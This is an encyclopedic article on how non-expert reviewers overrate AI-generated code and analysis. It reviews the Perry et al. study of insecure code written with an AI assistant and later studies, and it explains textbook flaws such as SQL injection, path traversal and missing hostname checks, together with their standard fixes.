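# Non-expert overconfidence when reviewing AI-generated code and analysis

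## What reviewing AI output involves and how overconfidence is measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now write code and analyse data on request, and a person usually decides whether the result is good enough to use. That person is the reviewer, even if they also made the request. Many reviewers lack the knowledge to judge the work. Researchers in computer security, human–computer interaction and psychology have studied how often such people accept work with serious flaws, and how sure they feel when they do. Overconfidence here means believing one's work or judgement is better than it is.

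### A function that works and can be attacked

Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, set programmers a small task. A database table called STUDENTS has a column for names and a column for ages, and the programmer must write a function that takes a name and an age and adds a new row. One participant asked an AI assistant for the function and copied the answer into the editor. The function built its database command by joining pieces of text. Given the name Maria and the age 20, a function of this kind sends the following command in SQL, the language that programs use to query databases:

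`INSERT INTO STUDENTS (NAME, AGE) VALUES ('Maria', 20)`

This works for Maria and for any other plain name a tester is likely to try. But nothing in the command marks where the programmer's text ends and the user's text begins. Suppose someone enters `Ana', 99), ('Eve` as a name. The quotation mark after Ana closes the name early, and the command becomes:

`INSERT INTO STUDENTS (NAME, AGE) VALUES ('Ana', 99), ('Eve', 20)`

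One entry has now added two students. On a database connection that permits several commands in one call, an attacker could use the same trick to delete the whole table. Programmers call this SQL injection, and the standard defence is a prepared statement: the program sends the command with blanks in it and supplies the name separately, so that the database treats the name as data whatever characters it contains. (An honest O'Brien would also break the original function, which might give a lucky tester a clue.)

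The function is functionally correct, meaning that it does what the programmer asked on ordinary inputs, but it also has a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker can exploit. Perry and colleagues graded correctness and security separately. An answer counted as correct if it added the entry and as insecure if it was open to SQL injection, so one answer could be both. Passing a test is evidence only about the input the tester chose, while a secure function has to withstand every input, including those an attacker designs later.

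In data analysis, too, code can run and still produce a result that doesn't deserve trust. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (Virk and Liu, 2025) describes an AI system that had to estimate how much sales would rise if a company chose the best price between $800 and $1,200. The system tried only $1,000. Its program ran without error, but the figure it produced did not answer the question.

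### The steps of a review

A review starts with the request, including requirements nobody wrote down. The database task doesn't mention attackers. A programmer who knows that public forms attract hostile input will add that requirement unprompted. Someone who doesn't know this will compare the code with the written request and find nothing missing. Virk and Liu point out that business users leave even more unsaid, because they tend to ask broad questions about goals without specifying a method.

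Next the reviewer reads the output or runs it. Reading it takes knowledge of the programming language or, for an analysis, of the statistics. Running it takes less knowledge. A person who cannot read JavaScript can still type in a name and see whether a row appears. Choosing which names to type is harder because it draws on the knowledge that person lacks.

Looking for flaws in AI output requires knowing how that kind of work goes wrong, which is different from understanding the output. A reviewer who has never heard of SQL injection can understand every line of a function and still have no reason to question the one that joins user input to the text of a database query.

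The reviewer then forms some degree of confidence in the work, either as a number or as a feeling that it is probably fine. To judge how confident to be, reviewers need a sense of how often they have been right about similar work, which requires feedback. They get little feedback on security, because a vulnerable function keeps working until someone attacks it.

Finally, the reviewer accepts, changes or rejects the work, which requires knowing how much harm each mistake would do. Suppose that accepting a flawed program does nine times as much harm as rejecting a sound one. If *p* is the chance that the program is sound, the expected harm is 9 × (1 − *p*) from accepting and *p* from rejecting. These are equal at *p* = 0.9, so the reviewer should accept only when the chance of soundness exceeds 90%. A reviewer who feels 92% sure about programs that are sound only 60% of the time will apply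 this rule correctly and still accept programs that they should reject.

### Who the reviewer is

People who check AI output fill at least three different roles, but studies often group them together as "users" or under "human oversight."

Some reviewers prompt the AI themselves and then decide whether to keep its output, as the participants with an AI assistant did in the Stanford study by Perry and colleagues. They knew exactly what they wanted, which helps, but if they forgot to put a requirement in the prompt, they could easily forget it again when checking the answer.

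An independent second reviewer checks finished work that someone else requested, as when one engineer approves another's change before it enters a company's software. This reviewer sees the work for the first time and has no prompt of their own to defend, but may know less than the requester about what the code is for.

Virk and Liu built their surveys around managers who read a description of the AI's work and never see the code. The AI system wrote and ran a program, then explained its methods and results in ordinary language, and marketing and sales professionals judged the explanation. In one of their illustrations, the program calls a function that does not exist. No reader could find that error in the explanation, because it appears only in the code. Such a reader can still judge the approach, for example whether the analysis tested the right range of prices. Virk and Liu also checked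 each explanation by hand and corrected it where necessary to match the program, so a manager who relies on an unchecked summary has a harder job than their participants did.

A finding about one of these roles therefore may not apply to another. A person can also hold several of them in one day. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that managers and other non-engineers at the AI company Anthropic write and deploy code, and that the number of code changes managers submit has doubled.

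A non-expert is someone who lacks the knowledge needed to judge the work at hand, even if they are skilled in another field. Perry and colleagues required participants to be able to read a simple programming loop but not to know anything about security, so a participant could be a competent programmer and still be a non-expert in security, which the researchers graded. Virk and Liu instead recruited people who worked in marketing, sales or business development and used marketing data at least monthly, but had no professional experience of programming or data science.

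Virk and Liu also labelled each flaw by the knowledge needed to spot it. One analysis meant to maximise sales treated a competitor's online advertising as something the company could adjust. Anyone who knows marketing can object to that without knowing statistics. Other flaws required technical knowledge, and some required only attention, so the same reviewer can have the expertise to catch some flaws in an analysis but not others.

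### How much code awaits review

The largest AI developers publish their own figures on how much of their code AI writes, and they also sell the tools that write it. In *Cloud Next ‘26*, Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), said that 75% of new code at Google was "AI-generated and approved by engineers" in April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026) gives 25% for 2024 and adds that outsiders can hardly check the timeline. According to Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes'*, Pichai has since stopped considering the percentage meaningful, because AI now influences nearly every line of code the company ships.

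Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, in May 2026, company records attributed to Claude, its AI model, more than 80% of the lines of code that entered its production software. By September 2026 the company was reporting more than 90% of "contributions", according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, which cites Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing. The two percentages may not measure the same thing. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that the company does not define a contribution in the filing, does not say how much of the code reaches production without human changes, and warns that third parties have not verified several of its operating metrics.

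The volume of code matters more to reviewers than the percentage. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that human code review had become a bottleneck. The company has added an automated Claude reviewer that reads every proposed change. These figures don't measure how closely people read the code, and Pichai's phrase "approved by engineers" could describe either a careful reading or a glance.

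Engineers at Google and Anthropic are also among the better-qualified reviewers, and there is less data on everyone else. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions from some 235,000 users of Claude Code, its programming agent, partly to learn whether people without formal coding experience can direct an agent through complex technical work. Of the 26 marketing and sales professionals Virk and Liu asked, 18 used tools such as ChatGPT daily or weekly to analyse data. That sample is far too small to estimate a rate for the profession, but it shows that the practice exists outside software companies.

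### Miss rate, false alarm rate and calibration gap

A reviewer can go wrong by accepting flawed work or by rejecting sound work. The miss rate is the share of flawed items that the reviewer accepts. The false alarm rate is the share of sound items that the reviewer rejects. Take an invented reviewer who judges 100 programs, 40 of them flawed:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed programs | 30 | 10 | 40 |
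| Sound programs | 45 | 15 | 60 |

The reviewer accepted 30 of the 40 flawed programs, a miss rate of 75%, and rejected 15 of the 60 sound ones, a false alarm rate of 25%. They judged 55 programs correctly, rejecting 10 flawed ones and accepting 45 sound ones. The calibration gap is average stated confidence minus the percentage of judgements that are correct, so a positive gap indicates overconfidence and a negative one underconfidence. If the reviewer was 80% sure on average, their calibration gap is 80 − 55 = 25 percentage points.

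This reviewer was right 55% of the time, but the review was useless for filtering out flawed programs. The reviewer accepted three quarters of the flawed programs and three quarters of the sound ones, so 40% of the accepted programs are flawed, the same proportion as before the review.

The calibration gap can also mislead. Suppose 10 programs in a batch of 100 are flawed, and a reviewer accepts all 100 while feeling 80% sure each time. The reviewer is right 90% of the time, so the gap is minus 10 points and they appear underconfident, even though their miss rate is 100%. A study that reports only accuracy or only calibration doesn't show whether the reviewer would stop a dangerous program, and both measures depend heavily on how many flawed programs the researchers put in the batch.

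Many experiments do not let researchers calculate how overconfident each person is. Perry and colleagues, for example, asked participants to rate on a scale how secure they believed their answers were. Researchers cannot subtract a percentage of correct answers from a scale rating, so they can use these results to compare groups, such as people with and without an AI assistant, but not to measure the gap between each person's confidence and accuracy.

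### Three meanings of overconfidence

Psychologists have used "overconfidence" to mean different things, and Moore and Healy distinguished three of them in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008). Overestimation is thinking one did better than one did, as when a student believes they answered five of ten quiz questions correctly but answered only three. Overplacement is ranking oneself too high against others, as when a student guesses that their score was the best in the class but half the class beat it. Overprecision is excessive certainty that one's beliefs are accurate. When researchers ask people for ranges they are 90% sure contain the true value of something, such as the length of the Nile, the ranges contain it less than half the time.

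The calibration gap does not distinguish between overestimating one's own performance and being too certain of a belief. When the only possible verdicts are "sound" and "flawed", a reviewer who is too sure of a verdict has done both, and no analysis of the answers can separate them. Moore and Healy criticize the most common design in the field, which asks people for their confidence on each question, for this reason. They prefer to ask for an estimate over a whole set, which reduces the problem. In a review study, that would mean asking reviewers, after twenty programs, how many they think they judged correctly.

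Overestimation and overplacement also tend to move in opposite directions. On hard tasks, people overestimate their scores but wrongly believe they did worse than others. Moore and Healy attribute this to limited information rather than vanity. Someone who expects to score 5 out of 10 but scores 2 has only a rough impression of how they did, so a sensible estimate lies between the two, perhaps at 3. They know even less about how others did, so their estimate of others' scores stays closer to the original expectation, perhaps at 4. If the others also scored 2, this person has overestimated their own score and ranked themselves too low.

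Judging unfamiliar code is hard for a non-expert. If the theory holds for this task, reviewers may readily agree that most engineers would do it better and still overestimate how accurate their own judgments are. Ranking themselves below engineers is therefore poor evidence that their confidence is well calibrated.

### Accepting wrong output without feeling sure

Overreliance means accepting wrong AI output, whatever the reviewer's stated confidence. It concerns what people do, while overconfidence concerns what they believe, and either can occur alone. Two participants in Perry and colleagues' study trusted the AI without expressing much faith in their own judgement. One could not remember whether a cryptographic key had to be a prime number but carried on, saying, "I will test this later but I'll trust my AI for now". Another, who described themselves as very weak at JavaScript, said,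 "I trusted the machine to know more than I did".

Such a choice can be reasonable. A person who knows no JavaScript and has no colleague to ask may do better by accepting the assistant's function than by writing one. Overreliance is harder to justify when it stems from automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of checking it oneself. A reviewer can also be overconfident without relying on the AI, as when they reject a correct AI answer in favour of their own mistaken one. To tell these cases apart, an experimenter has to record both what the reviewer accepted and how sure they were at the time.

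## The Stanford experiment on insecure code and self-rated security

The STUDENTS function was one of several short security-related tasks that Perry and colleagues gave to programmers, some of whom could use an AI assistant. On most tasks, people with the assistant wrote insecure code more often, and they were also more likely to believe their code was secure. Both findings come from 47 people, so one participant can noticeably change some of the percentages.

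### How the experiment worked

The researchers recruited 54 people by email and word of mouth at two large US universities and four companies, and gave each a $30 gift card. Some failed a screening question or quit, leaving 47, of whom 66% were undergraduates, 19% graduate students and 15% professionals. Most had programmed for five years or less, though one had programmed for 48.

Of the 47 participants, 33 could use the assistant and 14 formed the control group. The assistant ran on codex-davinci-002, an OpenAI model that continues whatever code or text it receives. Both groups could install any library and search the web, where they could copy other people's code. The experiment therefore compared web access alone with web access plus an assistant.

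Participants had two hours. Those with the assistant typed prompts into a separate panel and could copy the output into their editor. The researchers logged every prompt, response and copy. Afterwards, participants rated how far they agreed that each of their answers was correct and that it was secure, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

Participants were given six tasks. The three Python tasks were to encrypt and decrypt a string, sign a message with a given key, and open files only if they lay inside one directory. The two JavaScript tasks were to add a row to the STUDENTS table and display a user's text in a browser window. The C task was to turn a number such as 7000000 into the text "7,000,000". The researchers dropped the browser task from the analysis because its wording was so vague that many people displayed the text in a pop-up or printed it to the developer's console,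 where the intended security problem does not arise.

Two raters graded the answers against a separate list of possible mistakes for each task. They graded security as secure, partially secure, or insecure. They gave no security grade to answers that did not run, were blank, or used a library they could not identify. These answers still count in the totals, so a group can have a low share of secure answers because its code was insecure or because its code did not work.

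### What the two groups wrote

| Task | Secure answers with AI (33 people) | Secure answers without AI (14 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a string | 21% (7) | 43% (6) |
| Sign a message | 3% (1) | 21% (3) |
| Open files in one directory only | 12% (4) | 29% (4) |
| Add a row to a database | 36% (12) | 50% (7) |

The control group did better on all four, though it did not do well. Perry and colleagues posted the paper in 2022 and published it in 2023, and some of these figures changed between versions. In an earlier version, the AI group's share on the directory task was 9% and the control group's share on the database task was 64%, which differ from the figures here by one person and two people respectively.

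The directory task is the easiest place to see how an answer can look finished and fail. It is also the only task whose wording included a security requirement: the function must not open files outside a directory called `/safedir`. One participant asked the assistant for a function that opens a file, then added an instruction not to open anything outside that directory. The assistant produced a function that returns nothing if the path does not start with `/safedir`, and the participant accepted it. In Python, such a function looks like this:

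```python
def open_safe(path):
    if not path.startswith("/safedir"):
        return None
    return open(path)
```

The function opens `/safedir/notes.txt` and refuses to open `/etc/passwd`, a system file that lists user accounts. Someone who tried those two paths would conclude that it works.

An attacker can bypass this check with `/safedir/../etc/passwd`. The text starts with `/safedir`, so the check passes. But two dots in a path mean "go up one level", so the operating system goes from `/safedir` back up to the top of the file system and opens `/etc/passwd`, the file the function refused earlier.

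Symbolic links defeat the check in another way. A symbolic link is a directory entry that points to another place on the disk. One of the researchers' test cases was the path `/safedir/b/a.txt`, where `b` was a link to a directory outside `/safedir`. A programmer can't find the problem by reading the path, because only the disk shows that `b` is a link.

The remedy for both is to resolve the path first, which programmers call canonicalizing it. The program uses the operating system to follow every link and pair of dots, then checks whether the resulting location is inside the directory. Participants who got it right tended to know about canonicalizing already or to find it while searching the web. The raters graded an answer as partially secure if it blocked only the dots or only the links.

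On the encryption task, the AI group was more likely to use trivial ciphers that an amateur can break, such as one that replaces each letter with another. Other failures were much subtler. The participant with 48 years of programming experience, who had also taken a security class, received code that used AES, a strong standard cipher, in a mode that also produces an authentication tag. The tag is a short value that lets the recipient detect whether anyone has altered the message. The assistant's code returned the encrypted message without the tag, so the participant did not think one was needed.

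Signing a message went wrong mostly because of randomness. The task used ECDSA, a method of digital signature that needs a fresh secret number for every signature. If an attacker can predict that number, they can work out the signing key and forge signatures. The assistant tended to use libraries whose own documentation warns that they are insecure. One participant, with 44 years of programming experience but no security class, got a correct but insecure function from the assistant, fixed a missing import, wrote tests for correctness, and submitted the code once it passed. (Why people stop at tests of this kind is a large subject in itself.)

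The signing result, however, is weak evidence that people using the assistant wrote dangerous answers more often. According to the grades in an earlier version of the paper, 64% of the answers in each group were partially secure, all because of weak randomness, and neither group had any that were fully insecure. The control group had more secure answers, while the AI group had more answers that received no security grade.

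The database task gives cleaner evidence because the groups differed in how often they gave flawed answers as well as good ones. SQL injection was possible in 36% of the AI group's answers (12 of 33) and 7% of the control group's (1 of 14). The assistant sometimes wrote prepared statements, the standard defence, but more often built queries by joining pieces of text.

The C task was inconclusive. The assistant often answered in JavaScript or Go instead of C, and nobody copied its output directly. The AI group wrote fewer fully correct answers (15% against 21%) but also fewer that failed completely (48% against 64%), and security barely differed. Some people left out the commas, which made the task easier and gave them fewer chances to make a security mistake. In a separate C-only experiment, people with AI suggestions wrote only 10% more security bugs than people without them, according to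 *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024).

Perry and colleagues also used the recordings to trace the source of each mistake in the AI group. Mistaken handling of symbolic links came from the assistant in 73% of answers and from another source in 15%. For SQL injection, the figures were 30% and 6%. This is weak evidence that the assistant caused the harm, though the researchers treat it as further support. They counted a mistake as the assistant's whenever the assistant had been involved, even if the participant had also used the web. And if most of the code came from the assistant, most of the mistakes would too, even if it made them no more often than people do. The control group is a better guide to what would have happened without the assistant.

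Still, a flaw in the AI's suggestion could in principle be removed before any reviewer sees it. Sandoval, who led the C experiment, says in *Does AI Make You Write Insecure Code?* (2026) that he now wants to learn why models write insecure code and fix the problem at its source.

### How secure participants thought their code was

The finding on overconfidence comes from comparing people's ratings of their own answers with the raters' grades. In an earlier version of the paper, the average ratings for security were as follows:

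| Task | Insecure answer, with AI | Insecure answer, without AI | Secure answer, with AI | Secure answer, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | 3.5 | 2.0 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| Signing | 3.4 | 3.1 | 5.0 | 3.3 |
| Directory | 3.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Database | 2.7 | 2.0 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| C | 3.8 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 3.0 |

On every task, participants who wrote insecure code with the assistant rated their code more secure than those who wrote insecure code without the assistant. The gap was widest for encryption, where the ratings were about 3.5 with the assistant and 2.0 without it. A rating of 2 means "disagree", so participants who wrote insecure encryption code without the assistant mostly suspected it was insecure, while those who did so with the assistant leaned towards thinking it was secure.

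In the control group, participants with secure answers gave higher security ratings than those with insecure answers on all five tasks, although the difference on the directory task was tiny. With the assistant, the order was reversed on the encryption, directory and C tasks, where participants with insecure code gave the higher ratings. If that pattern is real, the assistant not only raised confidence but also made it a worse guide to which answers were safe.

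But the averages come from very few people. At most three control participants wrote insecure encryption code, so one more participant could have substantially changed the 2.0 average that makes the contrast so large. The 5.0 for secure signing with AI is one person's rating.

The comparison also has a flaw that a larger sample would not fix. The researchers controlled who got the assistant but not who wrote insecure code. Someone who fails at encryption using only the web may be a struggling programmer who knows it and submits a toy cipher because time is running out. With the assistant, that person might submit insecure code that looks professional, and so might a much better programmer who would have succeeded without it. The two groups who wrote insecure code may therefore differ in skill as well as in access to AI.

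The ratings were also not very high. A 3 means "neither agree nor disagree", so a 3.5 is only mild agreement. On the database task, people who had used the assistant and written code vulnerable to SQL injection averaged 2.7, slightly below neutral, but submitted the code anyway. The assistant's effect on the code was clearest on this task, yet its users were not especially confident, so "overreliance" describes their behavior better than "overconfidence".

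### Trust, copying and editing

Perry and colleagues also asked people in the AI group how much they trusted the assistant to write secure code. On every task, those who gave insecure answers trusted it more than those who gave secure ones. On the directory task, the average trust rating was 4.0 for people with insecure answers and 1.5 for people with secure answers.

The average trust rating of 1.5 comes from four people, and it does not show that distrust makes people write safer code. A programmer who knows about symbolic links will see that the assistant's path check is too simple. That knowledge lowers their trust and also lets them write a secure function, even if the distrust itself has no effect on the code. Trust could also depend on how the work went, since the researchers asked about it after the programming. Someone who had just corrected the assistant's code would have more reason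 to rate it poorly than someone who had noticed nothing wrong. To find out whether distrust itself helps, an experimenter would have to change people's trust, for instance by warning half of them, and then compare the two groups' code.

Copying is a more direct sign of acceptance than a rating. The researchers calculated what share of the assistant's outputs participants copied into their editors, and split the figures by whether participants had security experience:

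| Task | Copied, without security experience | Copied, with security experience |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption | 22.4% | 9.2% |
| Signing | 15.0% | 16.7% |
| Directory | 5.0% | 4.7% |
| Database | 25.3% | 6.7% |
| C | 0% | 0% |

On the encryption and database tasks, people without security experience copied far more of the AI's outputs than people with it. On signing they copied slightly less, perhaps because a weak source of random numbers inside a library is hard to notice even with some training. These copying rates cover all outputs, good and bad, so they don't measure how often people missed insecure code. People made an average of 4.6 requests per task, and someone who rejects three useless outputs and then copies an insecure fourth has a copying rate of only 25%, even though the insecure code ends up in their program.

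Counting copied answers also misses people who retyped or adapted what they saw, so the researchers measured how much text would have to change to turn the closest AI output into the submitted answer. By this measure, 87% of secure answers differed substantially from anything the assistant had produced. Insecure and partially secure answers ranged from near copies to heavy rewrites, so changing the code did not by itself make it secure. The measure cannot distinguish people who repaired the assistant's code from those who ignored it and wrote their own.

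### What people asked for

Only 1% of prompts to the assistant mentioned security or safety, and most of the tasks did not mention security either. One participant's prompt was an exception, with "make this more secure" typed above a piece of C code.

Participants were more likely to use the AI's output when their prompt already contained code, such as the first line of a function. They accepted the output of 42.7% of long prompts and 15.7% of short ones. About 61% of participants included earlier AI output in a new prompt, and some did so repeatedly. One kept giving the assistant its own code, including its choice of signing library, until the task was done. This kind of loop has no step where anyone checks whether the library was a good choice.

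Participants could also adjust the assistant's temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each next piece of text. At the default of zero, the model picks the most likely one. On the encryption task, 70% of people who left the setting alone wrote insecure answers, compared with 20% of those who changed it. On the database task, the figures were 47% and 20%.

Perry and colleagues suggest that temperature itself might affect security, but they also note that people comfortable with programming tools may be more likely both to change the settings and to write secure code. The second explanation seems at least as likely. It also applies to the abstract's claim that people who rephrased their prompts and engaged more with them wrote code with fewer vulnerabilities, since participants were not assigned to rephrase. The researchers also found that, within the AI group, people whose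 first language was not English were less likely to write correct code on the directory task. This difference did not appear in the control group. They wonder whether these participants found it harder to reword a request, and say that a larger study would have to check.

### Whether the difference is statistically significant

In the abstract of the full paper, Perry and colleagues write that people with the assistant produced "significantly less secure code". In statistics, "significantly" means that the result would be unlikely if the assistant had no effect, not that the difference is large, as most readers would assume. The usual measure is the p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real effect. By convention, researchers call a result significant if p is below 0.05.

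Several individual comparisons are statistically significant, and these support the word "significantly" in the abstract. The AI group used more trivial ciphers and wrote fewer secure signatures (both p < 0.05), and the difference in SQL injection had a p-value of about 0.04.

The researchers pooled the tasks in a logistic regression, which estimates how several factors together change the chance of a yes-or-no outcome, here whether an answer was secure. The effect of access to the assistant narrowly missed the conventional 0.05 threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056).

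The researchers also ran the regression separately for each task, using a stricter threshold because each extra test adds another chance of a false positive. With five independent tests and no real effects, the probability that at least one falls below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Dividing the threshold by the number of tests, to get 0.01, brings that probability back to about 5%. The strongest result, for encryption, had p = 0.018, which would be significant as a single test but not at the corrected threshold.

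The individual comparisons are also weaker evidence than they appear. Their tests use approximations that work well for large groups, but only four people in the whole study wrote a secure signature, and only one control participant wrote a query vulnerable to injection. Fisher's exact test, which suits such small numbers better because it counts the possible outcomes directly, gives p of about 0.07 for both the signing and the injection results.

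The size of the effect is even less certain than its existence. In an earlier version of the paper, the regression for encryption gave a coefficient of −1.63 for access to the assistant (p = 0.046), which means that the odds of a secure answer (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) were about a fifth of what they were without the assistant. The standard error was 0.82, so a rough 95% confidence interval runs from about one twenty-fifth of the odds without the assistant to almost no change.

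In the same regressions, having no security class mattered about as much as having the assistant on the encryption task. It mattered more on the directory task, where people who had not taken a class had about a tenth of the odds of a secure answer (p = 0.017), while the effect of the assistant could be chance (p = 0.39). This result may be more useful for understanding non-expert reviewers, but it too comes from one of many tests on a small sample, and people choose whether to take a security class.

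It is still reasonable to think that this assistant led these programmers to write less secure code. The control group had the larger share of secure answers on all four tasks that gave a clear result, and a p-value of 0.056 is hardly weaker evidence than one of 0.049. But "significantly" is accurate for only some of the comparisons, and the abstract applies it to all of them. Perry and colleagues wrote simply "less secure code" in the abstract of a version for a 2023 machine learning workshop, and that wording fits the data better. The stronger wording has spread further, and *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* repeats "significantly" in its summary of the experiment.

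### Students, short tasks and a model from 2022

Perry and colleagues acknowledge that students may not represent the people who use these assistants most. Professional developers may know more about security, have better reasons to test their code, and use tools adapted to their company's software. A student who receives a gift card for up to two hours of work loses nothing if the code is insecure. The researchers add that their interface's layout and response delay may have influenced the results, and that they would need a larger sample to detect subtler effects, such as those of a person's background.

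The researchers also chose the tasks because they are easy to get wrong in ways that matter for security. That makes sense in an experiment on vulnerabilities, but it means the percentages don't measure the share of insecure code in ordinary software. No second person looked at the code before the raters did. In a company, a colleague or an automated scanner might have caught the SQL query built by joining strings, which is a well-known mistake.

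The other obvious limit is the model, codex-davinci-002, which dates from 2022 and often could not tell that a participant wanted code in C. It completed text rather than holding a conversation, so it would not normally ask what the function was for or mention that a library was unsafe. Later models write much better code, but measuring how often they still leave a vulnerability for the reviewer to find requires later experiments.

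## What later coding studies confirm and what they do not

People often cite Perry and colleagues for a single finding, but their experiment combined two independent claims: programmers write less secure code when they have an AI assistant, and programmers overrate the security of their code. Later experiments support the claim about overrating and find it even in programmers who had no AI. Results on whether AI help makes code less secure are mixed.

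### Whether AI help makes code less secure

In *Lost at C*, Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) gave 58 students two weeks to write a shopping-list program in C, a language in which a small memory-handling mistake can let an attacker take control of a program. Half the students had an assistant that suggested code as they typed, using an early OpenAI model, code-cushman-001. Three of the researchers read every submission together, without knowing which group it came from, and marked each security bug.

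The students with the assistant had fewer severe bugs per line of code, as much as 22% fewer among functions that passed the tests. The researchers tested whether they could rule out serious harm, not whether the assistant improved security. They defined serious harm as a bug rate more than 10% above the control group's, a tolerance they chose following a convention in medical trials. They could rule out such harm for functions that compiled (p = 0.04) but narrowly could not for functions that also passed the tests (p = 0.06). *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* wrongly presents the 10% as a measured increase.

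The comparison also depends on whether bugs are counted per function, per line or in total. The assisted students averaged 2.21 severe bugs per compiling function, slightly more than the control group's 2.09. In total, their compiling functions contained 451 severe bugs, compared with 290 in the control group's, mainly because the assisted students got more functions to compile (204 against 139). Their code had no more severe bugs per line, but anyone reviewing all of it would have faced over 50% more of them.

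Sandoval and colleagues also traced where the assisted students' bugs came from. The students themselves had typed 60% of the code and 63% of the bugs, so their own lines were about as risky as the suggested ones. But one bug seemed to spread through suggestions. Some programs stored the memory address of an item's name instead of copying the name, so they might later read memory that held something else. In 17 of the 24 assisted files with this bug, it appeared in a suggestion before it appeared in the student's code.

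*A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot* (Asare, Asokan and Nagappan, 2023) studied 25 people, mostly graduate students, who each worked on two problems in C, one for a sign-in function and one for carrying out a list of transactions. Each person had GitHub Copilot, a commercial coding assistant, for one of the problems. Security scores ran from 0 (every flaw on the researchers' list) to 100 (none), and averaged 65.2 with Copilot and 66.3 without. Of the 17 people who got both problems working, eight scored higher with Copilot and nine without it. The researchers report that Copilot was associated with more secure code on the harder problem and made no difference on the easier one. With so few people, though, a handful of strong programmers in one group could produce that pattern.

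In a larger experiment, developers who used AI scored slightly higher on security on average. For *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) recruited 159 developers through the freelancing site Upwork to build part of a web application with user accounts and a list of links for each user. A third used no AI, a third used the free version of Google's Gemini, and a third used the paid version. The researchers told everyone to pay attention to security and gave each working program a point for each of five flaws it avoided. The average score was 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with paid Gemini. The difference between paid Gemini and no AI had a p-value of 0.025 in the main regression but 0.065 after correction for multiple comparisons, so the researchers report no significant effect.

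The share of working programs with each flaw is more informative than the average score:

| Flaw | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure password storage | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| SQL injection | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| Cross-site scripting | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| Cross-site request forgery | 96% | 93% | 96% |
| Improper input validation | 83% | 90% | 78% |

Cross-site scripting lets text typed by one user run as code in another user's browser. Cross-site request forgery lets a malicious website make a logged-in user's browser send a request the user never intended, such as deleting their links. Developers with Gemini made fewer mistakes with passwords and SQL, but nearly everyone left the application open to forged requests, whatever help they had.

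### Working code and the missing hostname check

Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, recruited 44 professional developers for tasks focused on security. Each developer did one Java task with Copilot, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and a different one without it. They could search the web in both cases and knew that the researchers would grade security.

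In one task, the developers had to open an encrypted connection to a server with JSSE, Java's standard library for such connections. In the other, they had to write the authorization step of a desktop program that counts unread Gmail messages. This step used Google OAuth, which lets users give a program access to their Google account without sharing their password.

Everyone produced working JSSE code, taking an average of 14 minutes with Copilot and 26 without it. On the harder OAuth task, 20 of 22 participants (91%) produced working code with Copilot, compared with 10 of 22 (45%) without it, and the average time fell from 62 minutes to 23 with Copilot. But none of the solutions was fully secure, with or without Copilot.

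The most common JSSE flaw is hard to notice because the connection works perfectly. When a program connects to `bank.example`, the server presents a certificate, a digital document stating which site it belongs to. The program has to check that a trusted authority issued the certificate and also that the name on it is `bank.example`. If it skips the name check, an attacker who intercepts the connection can present a genuine certificate for `attacker.example`, and the program will accept it. Java's basic encrypted sockets leave the name check off until the programmer asks for it:

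```java
SSLParameters params = socket.getSSLParameters();
params.setEndpointIdentificationAlgorithm("HTTPS");
socket.setSSLParameters(params);
```

All 44 developers left out the hostname check. Many also used an outdated version of the encryption protocol or did not specify a version (18 with Copilot, 19 without), and a few accepted any certificate (one with Copilot, two without). In the OAuth task, every program the researchers analysed lacked several standard protections, and two developers without Copilot also sent data over an unencrypted connection.

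This does not show that Copilot is harmless. If nobody in the control group writes secure code, an assistant cannot reduce the number of secure solutions, so Mousavi and colleagues could detect harm only as additional flaws. They found slightly fewer flaws with Copilot, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But Copilot doubled the number of working but insecure OAuth programs, from 10 to 20. A program that cannot log in never reaches a user, so an assistant that helps people write working programs can put more vulnerable code into use even when it adds no vulnerabilities.

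Perry and colleagues found more harm than these other studies, probably because of their tasks more than the age of their model. They also found little difference in security on their C task, and their clearest results came from encryption, signatures and database queries. Model age cannot fully explain the gap, since Sandoval and colleagues, whose paper came out three months earlier, used an older and smaller model. The instructions differed too. Asare and colleagues, Jost and colleagues, and Mousavi and colleagues all told participants either to write secure code or that security would count, whereas most of the tasks in Perry and colleagues' study did not mention security. A non-expert who asks for a working program is closer to the situation in that study.

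### Passwords before and after AI assistants

Programmers overlooked security long before they had AI assistants, and password storage is a well-studied case. A website should store a hash of each password, never the password itself. A hash is the output of a function that is impractical to reverse, so someone who steals the database cannot read the passwords. The function should also be slow, because an attacker can test guesses very quickly against a fast one.

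For *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (2017), Naiakshina and colleagues asked 20 students to write the password storage for a web application. They told half that the study was about how easy programming tools are to use, and told the other half to store the passwords securely. Nobody in the first group thought the task needed a secure solution. None of the students who tried to store passwords securely met current academic standards. The researchers did not measure confidence, but their result shows that people can miss a security requirement entirely even when no AI is involved.

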